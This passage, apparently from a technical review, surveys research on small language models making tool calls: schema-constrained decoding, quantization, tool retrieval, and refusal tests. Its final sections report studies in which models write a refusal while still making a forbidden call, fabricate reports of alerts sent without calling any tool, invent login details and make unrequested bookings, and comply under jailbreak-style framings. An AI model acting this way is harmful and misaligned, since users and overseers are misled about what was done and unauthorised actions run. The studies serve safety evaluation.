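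The calendar test is closer to a real pipeline. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. When it was prompted for JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the same schema was enforced, every call was again valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 wrong calls, only the duration was wrong. For example, the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting with Leo.

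Ray's explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and must use it to solve the problem and satisfy the format at the same time. The grammar also blocks intermediate steps the model might otherwise write down. This fits the results on arithmetic problems, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% when the grammar was enforced. Without enforcement, two thirds of the answers to those problems were invalid, perhaps because the model had written out its working.

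This explanation fits the calendar test less well. The request states the duration, so the model has nothing to work out, and the prompt in both conditions told it to return only JSON. If the format had simply overloaded the model, there should also have been errors in the date, topic and attendee. The 102 errors in a single numeric field may have a narrower cause in how the decoder handled numbers, but Ray did not isolate it. The Qwen models lost accuracy on the problem set with two different serving programs, so a fault in one program is unlikely to explain everything. SmolLM2's accuracy varied with the program.

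### Why Chavan found gains and Ray found losses

Constraining the output format can make a correct answer parseable, but it can also change the answer. Chavan's gains came from outputs that were invalid without the constraint. The same happened in Ray's tests with SmolLM2, where validity rose by 53.2 points and accuracy also rose. In the calendar test, every call was already valid, so the constraint could only do harm. Verma's Llama and Mistral models also produced only valid outputs, but at 7 and 8 billion parameters they lost no accuracy under the constraint.

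Unrepaired formatting is only part of the explanation, because Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of valid output on the problem set rose by 16.6 points while its rate of usable correct answers fell by 12.6 points. The scoring also differed. Chavan's function-call score checked that a parameter was present but ignored its value, so a 180-minute meeting would have received full marks. Chavan's extraction tasks did check values, but copying a price from a receipt is easier than solving a problem.

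The models also differ by a generation, with Qwen2.5 in Ray's tests and Qwen3 in Chavan's. Having 3 billion parameters was not enough to prevent the drop on Ray's problems, where Qwen2.5 of that size fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. The safest reading is that the effect depends on the particular combination of model, schema and decoding software, so developers have to measure it on their own tools.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

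Experiments outside tool calling disagree about whether the loss comes mainly from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Verma found nearly the opposite on school mathematics. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by anywhere from −3.4 to +5.7 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's result shows that the small average loss Lee and colleagues found from enforcement may not hold for a particular model.

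Galeone and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, again on school mathematics, and compared prompting for JSON answers with enforcing the format. They counted an answer only if it was both correct and parseable.

| Model | Simple prompt | Enforced | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |

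Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, produced the optimised prompts by rewriting the instructions over several rounds based on the small model's failures. Gemma solved 88.4% of the problems but scored zero because it put every answer inside Markdown code fences, which the parser rejected. Adding one line to the prompt to forbid the fences fixed most of these failures, and a parser that stripped them would have helped too.

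The results with an enforced format probably make constrained decoding look worse than it is, because Galeone and colleagues did not tell the models which format the decoder would impose. Lee and colleagues left out tests that enforced a format without telling the model, because this produces incoherent text. A pipeline that enforces a schema should also describe it in the prompt.

The studies agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model solve the task first and then put the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. In a smaller test by Ray, with four models and 20 examples per problem type, 40.7% of answers were right and usable when formatting came last, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. However, at 142 tokens a second, 100 tokens of reasoning add 0.7 seconds to a call that would otherwise take 0.2.

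### Plain instructions instead of native tool calling

Many models, like FunctionGemma, have a native format for tool calls with special marker tokens. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) replaces this format with ordinary instructions. The system prompt lists the tools, and the model answers like a chat assistant, with a JSON list of calls that is empty if none is needed. A separate small model writes the calls, and its prompt leaves out the main model's replies to the user, which keeps it short. The paper calls this method Instruction-Followed Function Calling and tests it on the live and non-live parts of the Berkeley leaderboard, version 3, where some items need several calls in one answer. The Qwen3 models reasoned before they answered.

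| Model | Live, native | Live, instructions | Non-live, native | Non-live, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.0% | 57.7% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.6% | 72.8% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.5% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 83.3% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 30.0% | 44.3% | 9.5% | 77.4% |

Instructions did better in nine of the ten comparisons. For Qwen3-4B on the non-live items, the gain was concentrated in the "simple" category, with one tool and one call, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 96.0%. In the three harder categories, it rose by one point at most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also scored only about 73% on the simple items with native calling, and did much better on items with several tools to choose from. This pattern suggests that the problem lies more in how models write certain values than in how they choose tools.

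After repeated trials on this benchmark, Taheri and colleagues added an instruction to their prompt telling the model to copy the format of the examples in each function's description, so that it writes "Paris, France" instead of "Paris". The instruction is sensible, since a real weather service might also reject "Paris". But the native models did not get this instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the native format.

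More than half of Qwen3-4B's gain on the live items comes from the parallel category, where the model got only two more items right. Scores in that category move in steps of 6.25 points, which implies it has 16 items. Phi-4-mini's native score of 9.5% includes zeros in three of four categories. This is probably a parsing problem, because Kovalenko and Redchych's test package also could not recognise that model's calls.

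The method is still worth trying, because a developer can test it by changing a prompt. Part of the result comes from reasoning, which raises Qwen3-0.6B from 62.3% to 76.5% on the non-live items but takes time. Running the small model before the main one also takes time, which Taheri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for applications that must respond quickly.

### Why a valid but wrong call is more dangerous

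A malformed call fails before it runs. The parser reports an error, and the pipeline can prompt the model again, pass the request to a larger model or notify the user. Retrying is safe even for a payment, because the call never reached the payment service. But the pipeline executes a valid call even when it contains a wrong value. The calendar accepts the 180-minute meeting and returns a success message, and the model reports success to the user.

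Enforcing a schema moves errors from the first group into the second. Per 1,000 problems, Ray's main test comes out like this:

| | Valid and right | Valid but wrong | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 120 | 495 | 385 |
| Schema enforced | 110 | 889 | Almost none |

These were mostly puzzles and the models were weak, so the proportions will be different for a trained tool-calling model. But a developer who tracked only parsing errors would have seen them disappear while the number of wrong outputs that software would accept rose by 80%. About a fifth of the malformed answers contained the right answer, the same share as among the valid ones, and when an answer is malformed the pipeline can detect the failure.

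For a calendar lookup, enforcement is usually still the better choice, since a wrong search does little harm and a malformed one means running the model again. For write calls, developers have to weigh the retries saved against the wrong calls that now go through. A stricter schema helps a little. The one in Ray's test required dates in a fixed numeric pattern, which rules out "soon" but not the wrong Friday. Once the decoder enforces the schema, checking the finished call against the same schema will find almost no errors. A useful check has to compare the call with the request. Even a simple rule that searched the request for the call's number, 180, would have stopped that booking, because the request was for a 30-minute meeting.

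## Experiments on compressed models and long tool lists

A model on a phone or laptop often runs under different conditions than in a benchmark. Developers compress its parameters so that it fits in memory, and a pipeline connected to several services may include hundreds of tools instead of a handful. Both differences can change which calls the model makes.

### Rounding one weight

Quantization rounds each of the model's parameters, also called weights, to one of a few allowed values. With *b* bits there are 2^b allowed values. Suppose the weights in a small block lie between −1 and 1, and the allowed values are evenly spaced over that range. The spacing is then 2 / (2^b − 1), and a weight of 0.62 becomes:

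| Bits | Allowed values | Spacing | 0.62 is stored as | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.624 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.133 | 0.600 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Each bit removed roughly doubles the possible error. At 2 bits the only allowed values are −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1, so this weight shrinks by almost half. Real formats limit the error by setting the range separately for each small block of weights.

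People accept these errors mainly to save memory. According to *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026), small open models almost never run at full precision. Models of 7 to 11 billion parameters need 14 to 22 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 to 5.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus some overhead. Decoding is also faster because the hardware reads less data per token. Many people who run models locally can't switch to a larger hosted one, for example because their legal or medical documents must not leave the building.

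### Three models that collapse at the same point

Prejzner tested tool use in three models at six levels of compression, with requests in Polish and tool schemas in English. The models had five simulated weather tools, and the longest tasks needed six calls in a row. Bielik-Minitron-7B is a cut-down version of Bielik-11B, retrained to imitate it, and PLLuM-8B is a Polish adaptation of Llama 3.1. The table shows the share of 67 tasks that each model completed.

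| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models collapse when compressed from 3 bits to 2. At 3 bits and above, none of them declines steadily. The 11-billion-parameter model's dip at 4 bits may be chance, since it is not statistically significant after accounting for duplicate tasks and the number of comparisons.

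Prejzner attributes the shared threshold to the 2-bit format itself because the models differ in size, training and ability, and their compressed files came from three sources. Based on the arithmetic above, the reason may be that the format rounds every model's weights equally coarsely. What a model writes after such coarse rounding probably depends on its training, which would explain why the three failed in different ways.

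At 2 bits, Bielik-11B mostly stopped using tools. In 37 of its 64 failures it answered immediately without making a call, and all but one of those answers reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. Fifteen of them repeated the 7.5 °C from an example sentence in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model ran for longer, and its median failure used six times as many tokens. PLLuM made much the same mistakes at every precision, mainly wrong values and calls in the wrong order. In an unsupervised pipeline, Bielik-11B's fabricated answers would be the hardest failures to catch, because the user reads that an alert was sent and there is no call for a guard to inspect.

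A fix for one model may not help another. At 8 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model often put the tool's name in the wrong field when a task required a third tool. Letting the pipeline try once to repair each malformed output raised the model's success rate from 44.8% to 56.7%. The same repair did not help Bielik-11B at 8 bits, because that model did not make this mistake.

Prejzner worked alone, and only 54 of the 67 tasks were distinct. Each figure in the table comes from a single run in which the model always picked its most probable token. When Prejzner let the 8-bit Bielik-11B pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, it completed 49 and 48 tasks in two runs but only 8 in a third, so a single run can make a model look much worse than it usually performs. The 2-bit result is more reliable because it appeared in all three models.

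### Recovering when a tool fails for a moment

*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026), from Duke University, tested models on tools that failed briefly, unlike Prejzner's simulated tools, which never failed. In each of twenty tasks, a model had to look up an order, a customer, a discount and sometimes a shipping fee, then submit the amount due. One call failed but would succeed if the model repeated it unchanged. Hu tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at 8 and 4 bits, with five versions of the instructions.

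The table gives the success rate at 8 bits minus the success rate at 4 bits, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model succeeded more often at 8 bits. A task counts as a failure if the model could not complete it even without a fault.

| Instructions | Llama, lenient parser | Llama, strict parser | Qwen, lenient parser | Qwen, strict parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example and retry rule | +27.5 | +12.5 | +33.3 | +31.7 |
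| Prose, version 1 | +5.0 | +10.0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Prose, version 2 | +6.7 | 0 | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | 0 | −28.3 | −28.3 |
| Terse commands | +28.3 | −15.0 | +17.5 | +17.5 |

The 4-bit version of Qwen did much better than the 8-bit version with numbered rules, but worse with terse commands. Differences in basic ability do not explain this reversal. On the ten tasks that both versions could complete without a fault, the 4-bit version still led by 50 points with numbered rules, and the 8-bit version led by 35 points with terse commands.

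For Llama with terse commands, whether the 8-bit or 4-bit version scored higher depended on the parser. The instructions were to give the amount as a plain number, but the 8-bit version often submitted an unfinished calculation such as `200.0 * 0.5`, which the lenient parser evaluated. This happened in 30 of its 38 successful runs, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version. When Hu rescored the same logs with a parser that accepted only plain numbers and clean JSON, the 8-bit version's 28.3-point advantage became a 15-point deficit. A payment service that expects a number would probably apply the strict rule, although a model might correct itself if told its answer had been rejected.

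Twenty similar tasks are too few to show which precision generally leads to better recovery, but they do show that a comparison made with one prompt and one parser may not hold for another pipeline.

Hu also ran Llama at 3 bits as an exploratory test. With the first prose version, it recovered in none of 32 runs, and in 31 of them its output described the temporary fault as permanent. It did much better with the instructions that required repeated attempts before giving up, though these differed in other ways too. For read calls, a developer can avoid the problem by having the pipeline handle retries instead of the model.

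Training can also change how a model handles a failed tool. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) examined 808 failures by a tool-trained model after temporary errors. The model made a wrong call in 53% of them, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered argument, and no call in the other 47%. Training under varied simulated conditions reduced the failures to 702, but 65.8% of these were wrong calls, so the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. That trade-off is reasonable for lookups, but for payments, making no call is safer than retrying with an altered argument.

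### Is compression harmless?

The claim that 4-bit models are nearly as good as the originals rests mostly on tests where each task is one question and one answer. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked the claim on τ²-bench's customer-service conversations. The final score did not change significantly in any of ten combinations of model and subject area. On telecom tasks, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits.

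However, the share of this model's calls naming a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the model usually had enough attempts left to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap in success rate between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

The 4-bit version made 1,646 such calls, and all but three named a tool that the 16-bit version had also wrongly tried. Jang and colleagues attribute this to near-ties in the model's scores for possible next tokens. Rounding shifts these scores slightly, which can change whether the model writes `move_event` or `create_event` if the two are almost level, but not if one is far ahead. If they are right, compression mostly makes existing mistakes more frequent, so a developer can look for them in the uncompressed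 model first.

The increase was significant in only two of the ten combinations, and the only model below 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, was unaffected. A call to an unavailable tool also fails before it can change anything, but it still takes time. The 4-bit Gemma made 9.4 calls per conversation instead of 7.3, which offsets some of the speed gained by compression.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding agents, which write a program, run it with a tool and revise it. They compressed the models to 4 bits with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which made the files about 3.4 times smaller. Across 115 programming problems with three runs each, no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This is weak evidence that compression did not harm the one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because it solved only 7.8% of the problems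 at 16 bits and the 95% confidence interval for AWQ includes a loss of 3.2 percentage points, or two fifths of its successes.

The way this model worked did change. At 16 bits, 17 of its 27 correct solutions came without running any code, compared with none of 25 under AWQ. The share of malformed tool calls depended on the method:

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.8% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
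| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Devstral-Small (24B) | 76.9% | 69.3% | 96.5% |

Of the two 4-bit methods tested on Devstral, one made its calls slightly cleaner and the other made nearly all of them unusable, so "4-bit" does not fully describe a compressed model. Together, these studies support only the claim that 4-bit compression often leaves the number of finished tasks about the same when the model can make mistakes and try again. A pipeline that sends emails or payments can't rely on second attempts, so its developer has to test the exact compressed file with the pipeline's own prompt and parser, and count wrong calls as well as finished tasks.

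### A catalogue of 443 tools

A long tool list takes a model time to read and can make its calls worse. In *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, Caldeira (2026) combined functions from the Berkeley leaderboard into a catalogue of 443 tools and gave local models 200 requests. In one condition, the prompt contained every schema, about 60,000 tokens. In the other, a search step picked about ten tools, which took 1,400 tokens. The table shows how often each model named the right tool.

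| Model | All 443 tools | About ten retrieved tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 84.5% | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 87.0% | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 91.0% | 12 |

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes a common way to do this search. A program turns the request and each tool description into lists of numbers, measures how similar the request's list is to each tool's, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the closest matches. In Caldeira's test, keyword search worked about as well.

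The numbers are consistent with each other. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 200, and ten average schemas from this catalogue would take about 1,350 tokens. But Caldeira mentions five models and gives results for only four, and the test appeared on a personal blog without peer review. The post is right in its main claim that an 8-billion-parameter model with a short list can beat a 70-billion-parameter one with the full catalogue, but the two were practically tied when both had the short list, at 184 and 182 correct out of 200.

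The score also does not cover arguments, so the share of fully correct calls is the same or lower. Caldeira notes that the leaderboard's requests often share words with the function descriptions. Search would be harder in a company whose tools have names like `sync_records`.

With the full catalogue, the two smaller Llama models usually failed to write a valid call, so the number of choices does not fully explain their low scores. *TSCG* (2026), which tests a more compact way of writing schemas, suggests that the JSON format is part of the cause. Across seven models and seven catalogue sizes, the compact schemas helped most where accuracy with JSON was lowest. This pattern disappeared when the compact schemas were compared with plain-text schemas instead.

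Academic studies find a similar but smaller effect. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three hosted models on 500 requests each with 10, 50 and 100 tools. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points between the shortest and longest lists, from 98.4% to 88.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy also fell as catalogues grew or as developers added similar tools.

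In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026), an independent researcher, ran a controlled experiment with three open models of 26 to 30 billion parameters on 119 tasks in a simulated company. A trained 4-billion-parameter model chose a short list of tools for them. With the short list, the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano, completed 56.3% of tasks, up from 36.1%. Gemma 4 stayed at 86.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 85.7% to 82.4%. A short list therefore seems to help most when a model struggles with the full one. *TRACER* (2026) reports mixed results for large models too. Three of four models did better when shown 5 of 128 tools than when shown all of them, but on a banking benchmark GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

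### When the search leaves out the right tool

A short list creates a new kind of error, because the model can't correctly use a tool that the search has left out. For a request that needs one tool:

```
P(right tool) = P(tool is on the list) × P(model picks it if it is there)
```

Suppose a model picks correctly 95% of the time when the right tool is on the list. It would get 86% of requests right if the search finds that tool for 90% of them, and 76% if the search finds it for only 80%. Either result would be much better than the 6% Llama 3.1 8B scored with the full catalogue. Llama 3.3 70B already scored 79% without search, so the weaker search would reduce its accuracy.

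Finding the right tools by search is harder when a request needs several. The request about Dana's meeting closely matches the descriptions of `move_event` and `send_email` but doesn't mention a calendar search, so the pipeline may leave out `find_events`. The model may then make up the meeting's identifier. In some *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) tests, search found the needed tools only slightly more than half the time, and scores were much lower than without search. Letting the model act step by step and use each result to choose the next tool worked better.

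Rai's trained selector missed a needed tool in only 3 of 119 tasks while passing on an average of 2.6 tools. But each selection took about 1.6 seconds, as long as FunctionGemma would need to read a 3,000-token tool list on the Pixel. A longer list makes omissions less likely but can reduce accuracy. In *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), lists of 100 retrieved items almost always included a right one, but the models were 10 to 16 points less accurate than with lists of ten.

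When the right tool is missing, the model should say that it can't do what the user asked. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this in Berkeley conversations that withhold a needed function for one turn. It used a generous standard, counting a conversation as a success if the model declined at any point.

| Model | Conversations in which it declined |
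|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 0% |
| xLAM-2, all sizes | Below 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% |

Model size made little difference within the Qwen3 family. Hammer and xLAM-2, both trained specifically for tool calls, declined least often. Zhao and colleagues reviewed a sample of the failures and found that xLAM-2-8B had called the withheld function in 92.3% of its failures in the sample. A pipeline can easily reject such a call because the function is not on the list. But if the decoder allows only names on the list, as Needle 2's does, the model may instead write a valid call to the wrong tool, and the pipeline will run it.

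Models sometimes do this even without such a constraint. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model made up login details and then made a booking nobody had requested. Many of the destructive calls that Kovalenko and Redchych counted arose the same way. Larger models have the problem too. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 could complete when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. The model reported that it had found no suitable tool and stopped in only three of these tasks, and it worked with the wrong tools in eight.

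A pipeline can reduce the damage by letting the model request more tools. The number of requests needs a limit, because unlimited requests made the selection system 14 times slower in Rai's exploratory tests with 2,000 tools. Rai's standard setup allows two requests.

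## Refusal tests: whether models decline calls they should not make

A model should sometimes decline to call a tool even when a suitable one is available, because the request is harmful or the user has no right to what they ask for. Such a call would pass every accuracy test described so far, because it would be valid and match the request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and refusal tests for tool use measure whether the models also decline to make the call.

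### Scoring an action instead of an answer

An assistant in a personnel department might have a tool called `get_record`. When somebody asks why Dana is on sick leave, the model writes "I can't share medical information about a colleague" and, in the same output, `get_record(employee="Dana Reyes", include_medical=true)`. The pipeline finds the call and runs it, because nothing in the loop treats the written refusal as an instruction to stop. The model can also refuse one round later, after the record has already been retrieved.

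A refusal test for actions gives the model simulated tools, sends it a harmful request and records every call. A program compares the calls with a list of forbidden actions, such as reading medical data without permission. Separately, a program or another model judges whether the text refuses. Each run then has one of four outcomes:

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| **Text refuses** | The request fails, as it should | The user reads a refusal, but the action has run |
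| **Text does not refuse** | The model does something else, or nothing | The model openly complies |

A test that checks only the text can't distinguish the two outcomes in the top row. A model that never uses its tools would get a perfect score on a test that covers only forbidden calls, so good tests also include harmless requests to check that the model still makes the calls it should.

### Refusals with a call attached

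*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) presents a benchmark built around cases in which a model refuses in its text but makes the forbidden call anyway. It covers six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field has seven harmful scenarios. Two are plain requests, and five use known tricks, such as asking the model to play a character without scruples.

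The six models in the table below are all frontier models that run on their providers' servers, so none counts as small. Each ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt described only the job and the tools. The safety prompt added instructions to check whether an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. The third prompt encouraged the model to call tools early and often.

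| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, tools encouraged | Text refused but call made, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

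Even with the safety prompt, the model made at least one forbidden call but refused in its final text in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs. This happened with all six models. In 167 of the 219 runs, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half of the 219 runs came from the legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" readily trigger a written refusal.

The share is higher when counted only among written refusals, which is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to believe a refusal. Under the safety prompt, the share of written refusals accompanied by a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it was 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

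Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after all calls had finished, so a model that read a file and then declined to share its contents counts as a failure. Such a refusal still keeps the data from the user if the tool only reads data, but it comes too late to help if the tool has already sent or deleted something. The scoring was also strict, since any call to a tool that handles sensitive data counted as forbidden in four of the six fields. On legitimate requests, the same rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

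Claude's lead in the table comes mostly from making no calls, which it did in 74% of the neutral runs. In neutral runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the prompt that encouraged tool use similarly came from calling tools less often.

In one infrastructure scenario, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it in its written reasoning, but still requested four production credentials because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. One such control blocked the calls in that run. A developer who leaves out these controls because they expect the model to refuse would have no protection in this situation.

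### The same requests with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested smaller models on 2,304 prompts, comparing each request with its counterpart in ordinary chat. The prompts form groups of three: a chat message with no tools available, a version that offers tools under normal wording, and a version that offers tools and adds pressure or a jailbreak-style framing. Half of the groups, 384 per model, are harmful. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe. One rule catches a payment whose approval field is empty or contains "skip_approval".

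Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

```
gap = refused in chat AND unsafe call with tools / refused in chat
```

A model that rarely refuses in chat therefore can't raise or lower its score just by refusing rarely.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, normal wording | Gap, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
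| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

The highest figure, 66%, comes from one model when the prompt pressures it. With normal wording, the gap ranges from 10% to 52% and does not follow model size. Qwen3-14B refuses about as often in chat as Llama-3.1-70B, but its gap is more than twice as large.

Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low gap makes it look like the safest small model here, but a developer who chose it for that reason would get a model that often fails to act.

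The versions with tools also name specific tools, while the chat versions do not. Part of the gap may therefore come from the wording rather than the presence of tools, and the design can't separate the two. Safety instructions in the system prompt narrowed the gap for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

### A weaker refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging these over many harmful chat requests, averaging them again over many harmless ones and subtracting gives a direction that separates the two groups:

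```
direction = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless)
signal    = how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction
```

If a model's refusals depend on this signal, harmful calls should be more likely when the signal is weak just before the model starts writing. In all five models, a weaker signal did predict harmful calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In every model except Llama, the signal was also weaker with tools than in chat.

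To test whether the signal causes unsafe calls as well as predicting them, Gupta and colleagues reset it in runs with tools to its strength in the matching chat. This stopped 20% of Mistral's unsafe calls, 34% of Command R's, 24% of Qwen's and 13% of Llama's. Gemma's fell by 90%, but it had made few to begin with. In most of the stopped cases, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that remained were still unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than it affects the call's safety.

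In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the refusal signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. A smaller increase cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing harmless calls. The direction used to represent this signal may also be an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, whereas removing a pure refusal signal would make them refuse less.

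### Small models with one web tool

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on small models in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, six of them below 10 billion. Each model had one tool, for fetching web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests gave a web address and asked the model to do something harmful based on the page. A harmless version of each request asked for a summary of the same page.

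The models called the tool on 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. They made 1,274 calls on harmful requests, and in 33.6% of these cases the same output also contained a written refusal. As in the personnel department example, the refusal and the call appear together, so the model looking first and declining later does not explain these cases.

Fetching a page is a read call and does little harm in itself. Nawal and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge whether the final answer was harmful, and added up both routes to a harmful answer:

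```
P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)
```

For Granite-3.1-8B, calls contribute 30.4% (44.3% × 68.7%) and answers without a call add 12.2%, for a total of 42.6%. Answers without a call matter because a test that counted only calls would have ranked Mistral-7B as the safest model. It called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest share of all, but often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67.2% of its answers were harmful.

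When a request kept a dangerous topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models called the tool almost every time, so they were not simply avoiding dangerous topics. Nawal and colleagues then wrote seven new versions of each of 147 harmful requests, covering every combination of a neutral topic, a neutral action and missing details. Replacing the requested action, for instance "explain how to produce" with "describe", raised the rate of calls by an average of 19 percentage points across all combinations of the other two parts. The average rise was 8 points for replacing the topic and 7 for removing details. When only the action changed, the rate rose from 48.8% to 81.6%. The rewriting sometimes made requests less natural or harder to act on, so the 19 points do not measure the effect of harmful intent alone.

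Combining a safety warning in the system prompt with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use helped a little. It lowered the average rate of harmful calls across six models from 57.4% to 43.2%, though the rate rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Teaching refusal in words and testing it in calls

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text might also make it better at declining harmful tool calls, if the two behaviors are partly connected. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests answered with a written refusal and 80 harmless instructions answered normally. None of the examples contained a tool or a call. They then repeated the test with the web tool.

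| Model | Calls on harmful requests | Harmful calls accompanied by a written refusal | After training on written refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 23.7% | Fewer harmful calls, but harmless calls fell to 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 11.5% | Harmful calls down 19.6 points |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 44.0% | Harmful calls down 54.8 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 46.6% | Harmful calls down 61.5 points |
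| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 27.5% | Stopped calling on harmless requests |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | Stopped calling on harmless requests |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 43.2% | Wrote tool-call tokens over and over |

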